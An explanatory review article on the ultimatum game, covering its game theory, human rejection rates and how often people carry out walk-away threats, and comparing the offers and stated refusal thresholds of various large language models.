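# Do language models carry out their refusals? Ultimatum games and walk-away threats

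## What is the ultimatum game, and when does a refusal cost something?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two players. The proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, called the pie, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. The economist John Harsanyi described the game in 1961, and Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment with it in 1982. It became famous because people turn down money in it. According to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, responders reject offers of a fifth of the pie or less more than half the time.

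Researchers now also give the game to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly for practical reasons. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that once a firm lets a model negotiate for it, the model's offers and acceptances directly determine the contract terms and the firm's gains. A model that threatens to walk away from a poor offer and then takes it will do badly against any counterpart who has noticed the habit. The ultimatum game is a simple version of that situation, with one offer and one answer.

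### The rules and the prediction

*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) defines the game with a pie of size *w* and an offer *x*. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets *w* − *x* and the responder gets *x*, but if the responder rejects, both get 0. The pie might be 100 points, for example, divisible into whole points.

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working towards the first. If the proposer has offered 10, the responder chooses between 10 and 0, and a responder who cares only about money takes the 10. The same reasoning applies to any offer above 0; at 0, the responder gets nothing either way. A proposer who also cares only about money and foresees this will offer 1 and keep 99.

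Those two plans (accept anything positive, offer the minimum) form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own plan. It is subgame-perfect if this also holds from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

If a responder plans to refuse any offer under 40, and the proposer therefore offers exactly 40, their plans form a Nash equilibrium. The proposer would lose 60 by offering less, because the responder would refuse, and the responder would lose 40 by refusing the 40. But if the proposer offers 10 anyway, a responder who follows the plan refuses and gets 0 instead of 10. The responder would then do better by dropping the plan, whatever they had announced beforehand, so the pair of plans is not subgame-perfect. Game theorists call the threat to reject 10 non-credible for this reason.

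All of this assumes that the responder cares only about money. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that rejecting a low offer is inconsistent only with that narrow view of utility, and becomes rational once the responder also values fairness or self-respect. If turning down an insulting offer is worth 15 points to a responder, they do better by rejecting 10, and can credibly threaten to do so. (Some decision theorists argue that even a responder who cares only about money can have reason to carry out such a threat.) A refusal of 10 is therefore evidence against the money-only assumption, and need not be a mistake.

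### The outside option decides what a refusal means

A player's outside option is what they get if there is no deal. Negotiators call it the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. In the standard ultimatum game it is 0 for both sides. Refusing costs a player the offer minus their outside option, so a refusal that loses money in the standard game would gain money if the outside option were larger than the offer.

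| Offer to the responder | Refusing when the outside option is 0 | Refusing when the outside option is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | loses 10 | gains 30 |
| 33 | loses 33 | gains 7 |
| 37 | loses 37 | gains 3 |
| 45 | loses 45 | loses 5 |

A responder with no outside option who rejects an offer of 37 points loses 37 points. If the responder is guaranteed 40 points without a deal, rejecting 37 leaves them 3 points ahead. By backward induction, the responder in this second game rejects anything below 40, so a proposer who wants a deal has to offer about 40. The threat to refuse 37 is credible even if the responder cares only about points. Only a costly refusal, which gives up an offer worth more than the outside option, tests whether a player will carry out a threat at a loss, because a profitable refusal requires only comparing two numbers.

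Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran both games on twelve models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. A responder who rejected an offer received nothing in one version and 40 points in the other. In the 40-point version, offers between 30 and 40 best distinguish a responder who follows the payoffs from one who repeats the familiar human pattern of refusing less than about a third of the pie. Both reject offers below 30 and accept offers above 40, but the first keeps rejecting up to 40 while the second starts accepting at about a third. One model, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers from 10 to 30 in this version but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting would have. A simple count of its rejections would suggest a tough bargainer, but all of those rejections earned it points,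 and it lost points only by accepting.

The same problem arises outside the laboratory, where the outside option is rarely 0 and the other side often does not know it. A buyer who leaves a shop because the shop next door is cheaper has given up nothing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lists "individually irrational acceptance", taking a deal that is worse than no deal, among the ways a model can destroy value for the firm it represents. Walking away from such a deal only shows competence, so a count of how often models walk away is weak evidence of their resolve unless it also records their outside options.

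### Thresholds, threats and refusals

Researchers can learn about a responder by asking or by watching, and there is more than one way to do each.

The quickest way to measure refusal is to ask for a stated threshold, also called the minimum acceptable offer, which is the lowest offer the responder says it would accept. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for the lowest share they would accept and why, but made no offer afterwards. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also asks for a minimum, out of $100, but under its rules the responder rejects any lower offer. The two numbers have nearly the same name, but the one in the altruism study is a decision within the game, while Araujo and Uhlig's is a statement that is never tested against an offer.

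A binding threshold is a shorthand for the strategy method, in which the responder decides in advance whether to accept each possible offer. It assumes that a responder who would accept 30 would also accept 35. In the direct-response method, the responder is told only the actual offer. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses direct response in its ultimatum game. The model reads how many of 100 tokens the proposer has decided to offer it, then picks "Accept" or "Reject".

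In standard theory, people should make the same decisions whether they answer in advance or respond to a move they have just seen. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, reviewed 29 comparisons of the two methods with human subjects and found no difference in sixteen, a difference in four and mixed evidence in nine. People punish markedly less when they decide in advance. In one experiment in the review, 42% of responders paid a small amount to punish a selfish move they had just seen, but none did so when they had to commit beforehand. Rejecting a low offer is a similar form of punishment, so advance answers may be a poor guide to how a responder treats a real offer.

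Researchers still use the strategy method because it yields data on events that seldom happen, which can include low offers. When Bin Tareaf had each model play both roles, seven of nine models never faced an offer between 30 and 40, because their own proposers did not make one. He therefore gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, and ran twenty games at each. The result is an acceptance function, which gives the share of offers the responder accepts at each size, measured from actual choices. The responder has a clear threshold if this share jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, but the share may also rise slowly, or rise and fall, and then no single number describes the function.

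A responder states a threshold to a researcher, but it makes a walk-away threat to its counterpart, saying that it will end the negotiation unless some condition is met, in order to get a better offer. In most experiments such a threat is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and binds no one. A responder who would settle for 10 has good reason to announce that it will take no less than 40. If it doesn't carry out the threat, it may have been bluffing, whereas departing from the threshold it gave a researcher suggests that it predicted its own behaviour badly.

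A follow-through rate compares what players say with what they do. It is the share of cases in which a player refused, counting only those where the condition of its threat or threshold was met and refusing was costly. Suppose a model threatens, in 50 games, to refuse anything under 40. In 30 of the games the proposer offers 40 or more, so the threat doesn't apply. In 5 of the remaining 20 the model has an outside option better than the offer, so refusing costs it nothing. That leaves 15 games. If the model refuses in 6 of them, its follow-through rate is 6 out of 15, or 40%. Including the 5 profitable refusals would give 11 out of 20, or 55%, which overstates how often the model carries out its threat when refusing is costly.

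### What a model can lose

A person who refuses $37 in a paid experiment gives up real money, but a language model receives none whether it accepts or refuses. Its payoffs usually exist only as words in the prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* states that its tokens "have real monetary value", but the model cannot keep or spend them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) assigns each point a hypothetical value of 50 cents, in line with experiments on people, and gives the model no memory from one game to the next.

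Psychologists also use unpaid ultimatum games with people. *Proposal Allocation Ratio as a Moderator of Interpersonal Responsibility Effects* defends the practice by citing studies in which hypothetical and paid games gave consistent results. This defence does not carry over to models. People know what an imagined $37 would buy, and researchers can check their answers against a game played for cash, but there is no obvious cash game for a model.

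Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tried something close to one, using gambles instead of bargaining. They had nine models choose between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble, then told them that the tokens would determine one of three things: extra computing hardware for the model or another AI, how strongly the recipient's later responses would be steered towards helpfulness, or money for a human. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift from the version in which the tokens had no stated use, 18 of them towards the safer choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not shift at all. So describing stakes can change what some models choose. Mikaelson and colleagues remain agnostic about whether any of the models treated the stakes as real, and a model might turn cautious simply because people write cautiously about things that matter.

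*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes incentives that are part of a task's reward structure, such as an expected penalty subtracted from the payoff, from bare remarks in a prompt about grading or user satisfaction. It reports that the bare remarks appear to have no effect. The payoffs of an ultimatum game are part of its rules, so they are closer to the penalty, while a line about "real monetary value" is closer to the remarks.

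A model can also choose an outcome consistently without working harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted rankings that predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the texts written for a high-ranked outcome over those written for a low-ranked one 51% of the time, which is chance level. A direct appeal for effort raised the figure to 77%. So a model's consistent choices don't show that the outcome it chooses affects its behavior in any other setting, and steadily refusing 10 points doesn't show anything like resentment.

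*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises the general question of what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of. Researchers can still draw some inferences when no real money is at stake. The stated payoffs determine which answer scores higher, so a researcher can see whether refusals depend on the offer and whether they shift when the outside option does. For Bin Tareaf, a model shows evidence of anything like a preference over outcomes only if it has a threshold and that threshold moves with the incentive. A researcher can also compare a model's threat with its next move, without taking a view on whether the model experiences a loss. This comparison is more informative when the model backs down. If it carries out its threat, it may do so because ten imaginary points are easy to give up, so the refusal is weak evidence of willingness to pay. If it threatens and then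 accepts 10, the prospect of losing real money can't be the reason, so the explanation has to lie in how it treats the numbers in the prompt or its own earlier words.

When a model bargains for a person, a refusal can cost that person money or goods. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses a game in which a person hands the proposer's role to a model and gets no money if the offer is rejected. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the company let Claude models trade their belongings for a week, with no human approval of any deal. In the one run that counted, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Turning down a good deal would have cost an employee something only in that run, because the other three runs were just for study.

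A model's choices can also depend on who the prompt says will benefit. Araujo and Uhlig asked both what the model would accept for itself and what a human user should accept. In the gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues, where the tokens had no further consequence, five of the nine models chose differently depending on who would receive them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 treated a gamble worth 10 tokens on average as equal to a sure 9.6 when it played for itself, and to a sure 7.8 when it played for a person. A refusal rate measured with "you will receive" in the prompt may therefore not hold when a model bargains for a user, who loses money with each costly refusal.

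## How often do people refuse unfair offers, and do they keep to their threats?

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran 21 ultimatum games in their 1982 experiment, with players who were new to the game and had 4 to 10 German marks to divide. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that seven proposers offered half, the most common offer, and that the average offer was 37% of the money. A week later only two proposers offered half, the average fell to 32%, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

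*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders rejected 16.2% of the offers. The sums being split were mostly small, with a median of $10.

The 16% rejection rate understates how often people reject bad offers, because most proposers don't make them. In a 1991 experiment by Alvin Roth and colleagues, American responders rejected 28% of all positive offers when splitting $10, but at least half of the offers of $3 or less.

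*Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) gives a finer breakdown by offer size. Proposers divided $20 and could either share it or grab $10 more for themselves. After a grab, the responder either accepted what was left or punished the proposer, which left both with nothing. Players met a new partner in each of 20 rounds and were paid for one round picked at random. The table shows the sessions in which players could not send messages.

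| Responder's payoff after a grab | Responder's payoff if the proposer had shared | Responders who refused |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $11 | 65% |
| $2 | $12 | 48% |
| $3 | $13 | 38% |
| $4 | $14 | 23% |
| $5 | $15 | 8% |

As a group, these people have no single threshold at which they switch from refusing to accepting. The share who refuse falls gradually as the offer grows, and even at $1 a third of them accept. The proposer's alternative, shown in the middle column, also differed between offers. A proposer who left the responder $1 could have chosen a nearly equal split of $9 and $11, whereas one who left $5 could only have kept $5 and given away $15. Refusals may therefore have fallen partly because the proposer had a better excuse, and not just because the offer was larger.

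### Other places and larger sums

Refusing low offers is common among the people economists usually test, but they are a narrow group. Of the 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, 28 came from the United States, and nearly two thirds came from groups made up mostly of economics or business students. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers offered 26% on average, and responders refused only one of 21 offers. Henrich and a larger team then ran it in 15 small-scale societies and found large differences between them, with higher offers where people relied more on markets in their daily lives.

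Differences between industrialised countries are harder to attribute to culture. Roth's team found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and a later study found the reverse. Most such comparisons use one city per country, so they can't separate national differences from local ones. In the pooled data, offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but responses did. For offers of the same size, Asian responders rejected more often than American responders, and responders in the eastern United States more often than those in the west. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that national scores for individualism, trust, respect for authority and income inequality did not help explain the variation in refusals.

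The amount of money at stake has a clearer effect on refusals, although researchers took a long time to find it. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, note that many people might refuse 1% of ten dollars and ask how many would refuse 1% of ten million. Earlier experiments with larger sums had found little change in responders' behaviour. But proposers seldom make low offers, so few responders in those experiments had the chance to refuse one at high stakes.

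Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in villages in northeast India, where a research budget can fund far larger stakes relative to local wages, and worded the instructions to draw low offers from proposers. According to *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), 916 people played for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Andersen's team found that responders were less likely to reject the same share of a larger sum, and that rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose. A fifth of the largest sum was worth 320 hours of work, so a responder who refused it would have given up about two months' pay. Polachek and colleagues cite another research team's caution that the sample was fairly small for a claim about people in general.

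The pooled data also show that people reject offers less often when the pie is larger, but that they care a lot about their relative share. Making the pie about 48% larger lowered the rejection rate only as much as raising the share offered by one percentage point.

### Inequality, bad intentions or spite

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known explanation in 1999. In their model people care about money but also dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the one behind. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, set out the formula and what follows from it for a responder. For a player who gets *x* while the other gets *y*, utility is

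*u* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α measures how much a player minds having less than the other player, and β measures how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1, since at β = 1 a player would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

Suppose the responder gets an offer *x* worth less than half of a pie *w*. The proposer would keep *w* − *x*, so accepting leaves the responder behind by *w* − 2*x*. Accepting is then worth *x* − α(*w* − 2*x*), and rejecting is worth 0, because both players get nothing and are equal. The two are level at

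*x* = α*w* / (1 + 2α)

With α = 1 and a pie of 100, the threshold is 100/3, or about 33. The responder accepts an offer of 34, which is worth 34 − 32 = 2, and refuses 33, which is worth 33 − 34 = −1. The threshold never exceeds half of the pie, however large α is.

Fehr and Schmidt also used earlier experiments to estimate how α varies between people. They put it at 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for another 30%, 1 for a further 30% and 4 for the last 10%. With a pie of 100, the corresponding thresholds are 0, 25, 33 and 44. An offer of 40 would then be refused by 10% of responders, an offer of 30 by 40%, and an offer of 20 by 70%. These rates roughly match the usual results, which is expected because the model was fitted to such games.

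The formula fits other results less well. In the game of Dufwenberg and colleagues, the same distribution implies that 70% of responders refuse every offer from $1 to $4, because all of these are below a quarter of the pie. The actual refusal rate fell from 65% to 23% over that range. The threshold is also the same share of the pie, α/(1 + 2α), whatever the pie's size, so the formula cannot account for the villagers who stopped refusing when the sums grew.

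Results from games about losses are also hard to explain. Each player typically starts with $10, and the pair must divide a loss of $10. If the responder rejects the division, both lose everything. The final payoffs are the same as in an ordinary game over $10. Yet when Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies of loss-sharing in this and a related game, responders demanded significantly more than they did when dividing gains. People normally give more weight to losses than to gains, which should make responders more willing to accept a division and keep some of their money. To account for the opposite result, Cochard and Flage add a further parameter that makes people mind inequality more when they are losing.

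Another possible explanation is that people punish a proposer's intentions. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in an experiment published in 2003. Responders faced the same offer each time, 2 points out of 10, while the experimenters varied what else the proposer could have offered. When the other option was an even split, 44% of responders refused the 2 points. The refusal rate was 27% when the other option was 8 points for the responder and 2 for the proposer, 18% when the proposer had no other option, and 9% when the only other option was to offer nothing.

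The offer was identical in all four cases, so a responder who cared only about outcomes would have given the same answer each time. Intentions clearly matter to many people, but they can't be the whole explanation, because nearly a fifth refused when the proposer had no choice. The 27% is a useful comparison for the bottom row of the table above, where the proposer's only alternative was also to swap places with the responder.

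People may also refuse out of spite. Refusing 20 out of 100 costs the responder 20 and the proposer 80, and someone who simply enjoys the proposer's loss may think that worthwhile. In the ultimatum game, researchers can't tell this person from one who dislikes inequality, because a refusal both lowers the proposer's payoff and closes the gap between the two players.

The dictator game helps to separate the motives for refusing. One player divides the money and the other has no say, so a spiteful or selfish person can keep everything. One survey, which Cochard and Flage cite, found that 64% of dictators give something and that the average gift is 28% of the money. If a sense of fairness drove all refusals, the people who refuse low offers should also be generous dictators. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite work that found only some of them are. They also fitted their own model, which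 allowed for three types of people, to data from another experiment. Of the two types who would refuse positive offers, one gave a substantial share as dictator and the other gave nothing.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model combines Fehr and Schmidt's two terms with a moral one. A moral person asks what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Someone who offers 30 but refuses anything under 40 would get nothing from a copy of themselves, so moral reasoning alone never produces a refusal. In the model, a person refuses a positive offer if and only if they have some spite, meaning a dislike of the other player's gains when one is behind. Fehr and Schmidt call this aversion to inequality. For people with little spite, stronger moral concern raises the lowest offer they will accept. The evidence from dictators shows that some people who refuse unfair offers have no wish to be fair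 themselves.

Refusals in the impunity game are hard to explain in any of these ways. In this game, the proposer keeps their own share even if the responder refuses. Refusing 20 out of 100 leaves the responder with 0 and the proposer with 80, so it punishes nobody and widens the gap. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported in 2009 that 30% to 40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal. Yamagishi's team concluded that emotions commit people to refusing, even when a refusal achieves nothing. The lower rate in the impunity game suggests that many responders care about the effect on the proposer, but a sizeable group refuses even when there is none.

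### When people announce a refusal

In the experiments so far, responders could not speak before the offer. If players cared only about money, letting responders speak first would change nothing, because their threats would not be credible.

Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003), in *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, found that lies and threats affected both offers and responses in ultimatum games, in the short term and over a longer run of games. Each side lacked some information about the other, and players could lie about what they knew. Deceived players could later discover the lie and retaliate. According to a summary by Dufwenberg and colleagues, responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers, and were also more likely to reject the low offers they did receive. Dufwenberg and colleagues report a similar pattern from an experiment by Frederick Rankin, in which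 responders could send only a non-binding request for an amount. Proposers offered more when the request was higher, and responders rejected offers more often when they had been able to make a request.

These comparisons show that people who threaten refuse more than people who don't, but they don't give a follow-through rate.

Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, counted how many threats people carried out. They paired business and economics students in Stockholm, who played once and anonymously. One student, the seller, could invest 60 Swedish kronor (about $8 at the time) to create 100 kronor to share with the other, the buyer. The buyer then proposed a split, which the seller accepted or rejected. The seller could not recover the 60 kronor either way, so the last two moves form an ordinary ultimatum game, except that the responder, here the seller, has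 already paid to create the money being split. A split of 80 for the seller and 20 for the buyer leaves each with a net gain of 20.

When nobody could send messages, 14 of 40 sellers invested. They rejected the three lowest of the 14 offers they received. In a separate group of 33 pairs, sellers could send a message with their investment. Of the 21 who invested, nine threatened to reject anything below the split they proposed. Four buyers met the demand and five offered less. Only one of the five sellers who were offered less carried out the threat, rejecting an even split of the 100. Another had threatened to refuse anything under 80 but accepted 30.

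People kept their promises much more often than they carried out their threats. When buyers could write to sellers before the investment, ten of the 16 investments followed an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and the buyers kept all ten promises.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the contrast by adding the discomfort of breaking one's word to Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If a seller has threatened to refuse anything under 80 kronor and is offered just below that, a seller who cares only about money will carry out the threat only if the discomfort of backing down outweighs 80 kronor. A seller with α = 1 also dislikes inequality, and refusing would leave them 60 kronor behind the buyer because they alone paid for the investment, so their discomfort must outweigh 140 kronor. In this case, caring about fairness makes the threat harder to carry out, although it makes a promise to share fairly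 easier to keep.

The Stockholm sellers made unusually ambitious threats, demanding well over half of the amount being divided. In an ordinary ultimatum game, people threaten to refuse a small share, and refusing leaves both players with the same amount. The experiment also had only five threats, one of which was carried out, and that is too few to support a strong conclusion.

*Threats*, by Dufwenberg and colleagues, reports an experiment with 294 participants. In half of the sessions, the responder could write freely to the proposer. In one version, the message came before the proposer's move. In the other, the responder could write only after the proposer had chosen to grab, and the proposer then decided whether to go through with it. Slightly more than half of all the messages contained a threat to punish.

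| Experiment | Threats sent | Threats defied | Threats carried out | Follow-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellingsen and Johannesson | 9 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Dufwenberg and colleagues, message before the first move | 401 | 137 | 59 | 43% |
| Dufwenberg and colleagues, message after a first grab | 308 | 139 | 60 | 43% |

Everyone who refused gave up money, because they got nothing without a deal. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, since if people carried out 43% of their defied threats, a sample of five would include one refusal or none about 29% of the time. A refusal also cost at most $5 in the larger experiment, while the one Stockholm seller who followed through gave up 50 kronor, or about $6.

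So people who make threats back down more often than not. They are still more likely to punish a grab than responders who made no threat, of whom only 18% did so in the first version and 23% in the second. Proposers also shared more often after a threat. In the first version, they shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after other messages.

It is harder to tell whether making a threat makes someone more likely to punish. Across all games, responders punished 30% of grabs whether or not they could send messages. This could mean that threats only revealed who would have punished anyway. But messages also deterred some grabs, so the grabs that remained are not directly comparable with those in sessions without messages. Dufwenberg and colleagues therefore asked responders in every game how likely they were to punish if the proposer grabbed. Being able to send messages raised the average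 answer by about 6 percentage points, so making a threat does seem to have some effect on willingness to punish.

Responders' private forecasts predicted their actions well, with a correlation of 0.73. Once the analysis includes the forecast, whether the responder made a threat adds no predictive power. Responders who threatened and then backed down had often told the researchers beforehand that they would. Their threats were bluffs more than failures of resolve, and the bluffs worked because proposers took them more seriously than responders meant them. With messages sent before the first move, proposers on average put the chance of punishment at 60%, while responders put it at 45%. Without messages, the figures were 41% and 38%.

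Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) argue in *Credible Threats* that a threat can also create the motive to carry it out. In their theory, people get angry when they receive less than they expected, and anger makes them willing to pay to hurt whoever is responsible. In the game where a grab cuts the responder's payoff from $11 to $1, a responder who expected the grab isn't frustrated and takes the dollar, but one who expected the proposer to share gets $10 less than expected, and even a slight tendency to anger is enough to make them refuse. A threat that both sides believe raises the responder's expected payoff, which makes them angrier if the proposer grabs anyway.

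The data fit the theory in part. Responders who expected the proposer to share were more likely to punish a grab. But when the 2019 analysis controls for that expectation, the coefficient linking threats to punishment falls only slightly, from 1.23 to 1.04. Something else must also connect the two, and reluctance to go back on one's word is a natural candidate.

A separate experiment by Tingley and Walter supports the same conclusion. Players defending a position against possible entrants could send threats at no cost. The threats deterred opponents in early rounds, and the defenders became more eager to fight after sending them.

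Any follow-through rate is hard to interpret because proposers choose which threats to defy. If they can tell bluffs from serious threats, they will defy mainly the bluffs, and the rate will understate how many threats people meant. A referee raised this about the Stockholm experiment. Ellingsen and Johannesson doubt that people can spot a bluff in a short written note, but they concede that only a different experiment could settle the question.

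### Deciding in advance, and for imaginary money

The evidence on the thresholds people state in advance is mixed. Brandts and Charness found that people punish less when they decide in advance, as the strategy method requires. In ultimatum games, however, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in experiments that used this method than in those that didn't. Cochard and Flage also report that responders demand more under the strategy method.

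The survey by Brandts and Charness deserves more trust on this point because it covers experiments designed to compare the two methods, while the pooled ultimatum results come from different laboratories with different players. About 12 of the 75 pooled results used the strategy method, and Oosterbeek and colleagues explain that nine rejection rates are missing because such studies often don't yield one. The 13-point difference may rest on as few as three results. All the strategy-method studies in that pool also asked for a single cut-off, and people who must name the least they will accept may treat it as a question of principle.

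If anger at a disappointing offer drives refusals, people may punish less when they decide in advance, because they have nothing to be angry about yet. In a small ultimatum game described in *Threats*, responders with high expectations punished low offers when they met them directly, but not when they decided in advance. The method seems to matter less when no punishment is involved. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) had groups of five decide whether to cooperate or defect, using both methods, and found no significant difference between the methods.

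The large surveys are little help on games played for imaginary money. Oosterbeek and colleagues left out four studies because the players had no real cash at stake. Some psychologists cite agreement between paid and unpaid games, which is believable for small sums, since refusing $2 out of $10 costs so little that people can easily imagine doing it. The results from the Indian villages suggest that the agreement might not hold for large sums. People there nearly stopped refusing when months of wages were at stake, whereas someone who only imagines such a sum can refuse on principle without losing any money.

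## What do language models offer, and what do they say they would refuse?

People offer about 40% of the pie on average. Language models differ too much from each other for an overall average to be informative. In the experiments below, models' average offers range from 2% to 68%, and their average stated thresholds from 0.2% to 47%.

Early studies emphasized how much the models behaved like people. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people who had played economic games on an online platform. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which collects such comparisons, reports that Mei's team found the models on average statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen person and, if anything, more considerate of the other player.

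That result is weaker than it sounds, because a model can pass the test by giving the same common answer every time, even though people's answers vary widely. The test draws one answer from the model and one from a person, and checks which is more typical of people. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, applied it to four later models, using Mei's tasks and human data. In all 100 runs as a responder, GPT-4o named $1 out of $100 as the least it would accept, and it still passed. Across five decisions in four games, its answers varied about a quarter as much as people's did.

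### Six models in both roles

Araujo and Uhlig ran the broadest experiment on stated thresholds. They gave six models pies of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI, which makes 16 situations in each role. They first ran each situation 100 times, then settled on 50 because the answers barely varied. The model began each repetition with no memory of earlier ones. It had to write a short rationale and then a number, and the researchers discarded incomplete answers and splits that did not add up to the pie.

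| Model | Average offer | Average stated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini comes closest to the textbook solution as both proposer and responder. Its minimum acceptable offer averages about two cents out of $10. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the two smallest models, offer well over half of the money and also have the highest minimums.

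No model in the responder role received an offer, so none had to turn down money to keep to its stated threshold. The question also resembles one from an economics exam, and in many of the rationales for low thresholds, the models use backward induction as a student would. So a threshold of 0.2% may be the model's solution to the game rather than a forecast of what it would do. A model that states a threshold may also have no real cut-off, since three of the twelve models to which Bin Tareaf made actual offers had none.

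The averages in the table also cover different mixtures of situations, which matters because the same model can give very different numbers in different situations. Out of a possible 800 usable thresholds, GPT-5 mini supplied 795, DeepSeek's model 710, and the small Llama model 597. For DeepSeek's model, one of the four pairings of players seems to be missing entirely.

### How the size of the pie and the other player change the answer

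Four of the six models offered a smaller share of the pie as it grew, although theory predicts the same share for every size. For each tenfold increase in the pie, the average share offered fell by about 13 percentage points for the small Llama model, 9 for the large one, and 5 each for Mistral and DeepSeek's model. The share GPT-5 mini offered did not change, and Gemma's rose by 6 points.

Stated thresholds fell by 5 to 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pie for DeepSeek's model, Gemma and the small Llama model. Refusals by people in the Indian villages also fell as the pie grew. The size of the pie made no difference for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. The large Llama model's threshold rose with the pie, but only when it played for itself against another AI. In that pairing, the estimate of its threshold from Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression was about 2% of a $10 pie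 and 53% of a $10,000 pie.

For several models, the offer depends more on who is playing than on the stakes. DeepSeek's model offers 33% on average, but that average doesn't reflect how it treats people or AIs. It offers a person about half of the money, whether it plays for itself or advises someone. When it advises a person who faces an AI, it recommends offering 10%. When it plays for itself against an AI, its offer drops from 54% to about 6% as the stakes rise from $10 to $10,000.

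When Gemma advises a person who faces an AI, it recommends giving away almost nothing of a $10 pie but about 86% of a $10,000 pie. No familiar account of fairness or self-interest would predict that. Yet the answers within each situation are consistent, and once the regression includes the size of the pie, both players and their combinations, it explains at least 84% of the variation in offers for four of the models. It explains much less for GPT-5 mini (29%) and Mistral (14%). Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models' behaviour is varied but predictable. But it is predictable mainly to someone who has already measured the same model in the same situation.

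### Offers of more than half

Araujo and Uhlig call offers well above half of the pie "altruistic", and they examine the models' rationales for making them. The most common reason is that a lower offer might be rejected. In one example, Mistral advises a person with $10 to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, on the grounds that the other side needs enough of an incentive to accept. Other rationales recommend a large offer as the safe choice because the responder's needs or threshold are unknown. Some rationales wrongly describe the game as zero-sum, although a rejection costs both players money, or appeal to tit-for-tat, which makes no sense in a single-round game.

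Fear of rejection could justify an offer of 90 out of 100 only if the proposer believed that the responder would accept an even split less than 20% of the time. Offering 90 leaves the proposer with at most 10, while an even split leaves 50 if it is accepted. Such a belief would be odd, and the models' answers as responders show no sign of it. In the $10 game between two AIs, the large Llama model offers about 92% but says it would accept about 2% as a responder. Either it expects other AIs to be far more demanding than its own answer suggests, or its offer is not based on any estimate of what the other side would accept. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a rationale does not show how the model arrived at its number.

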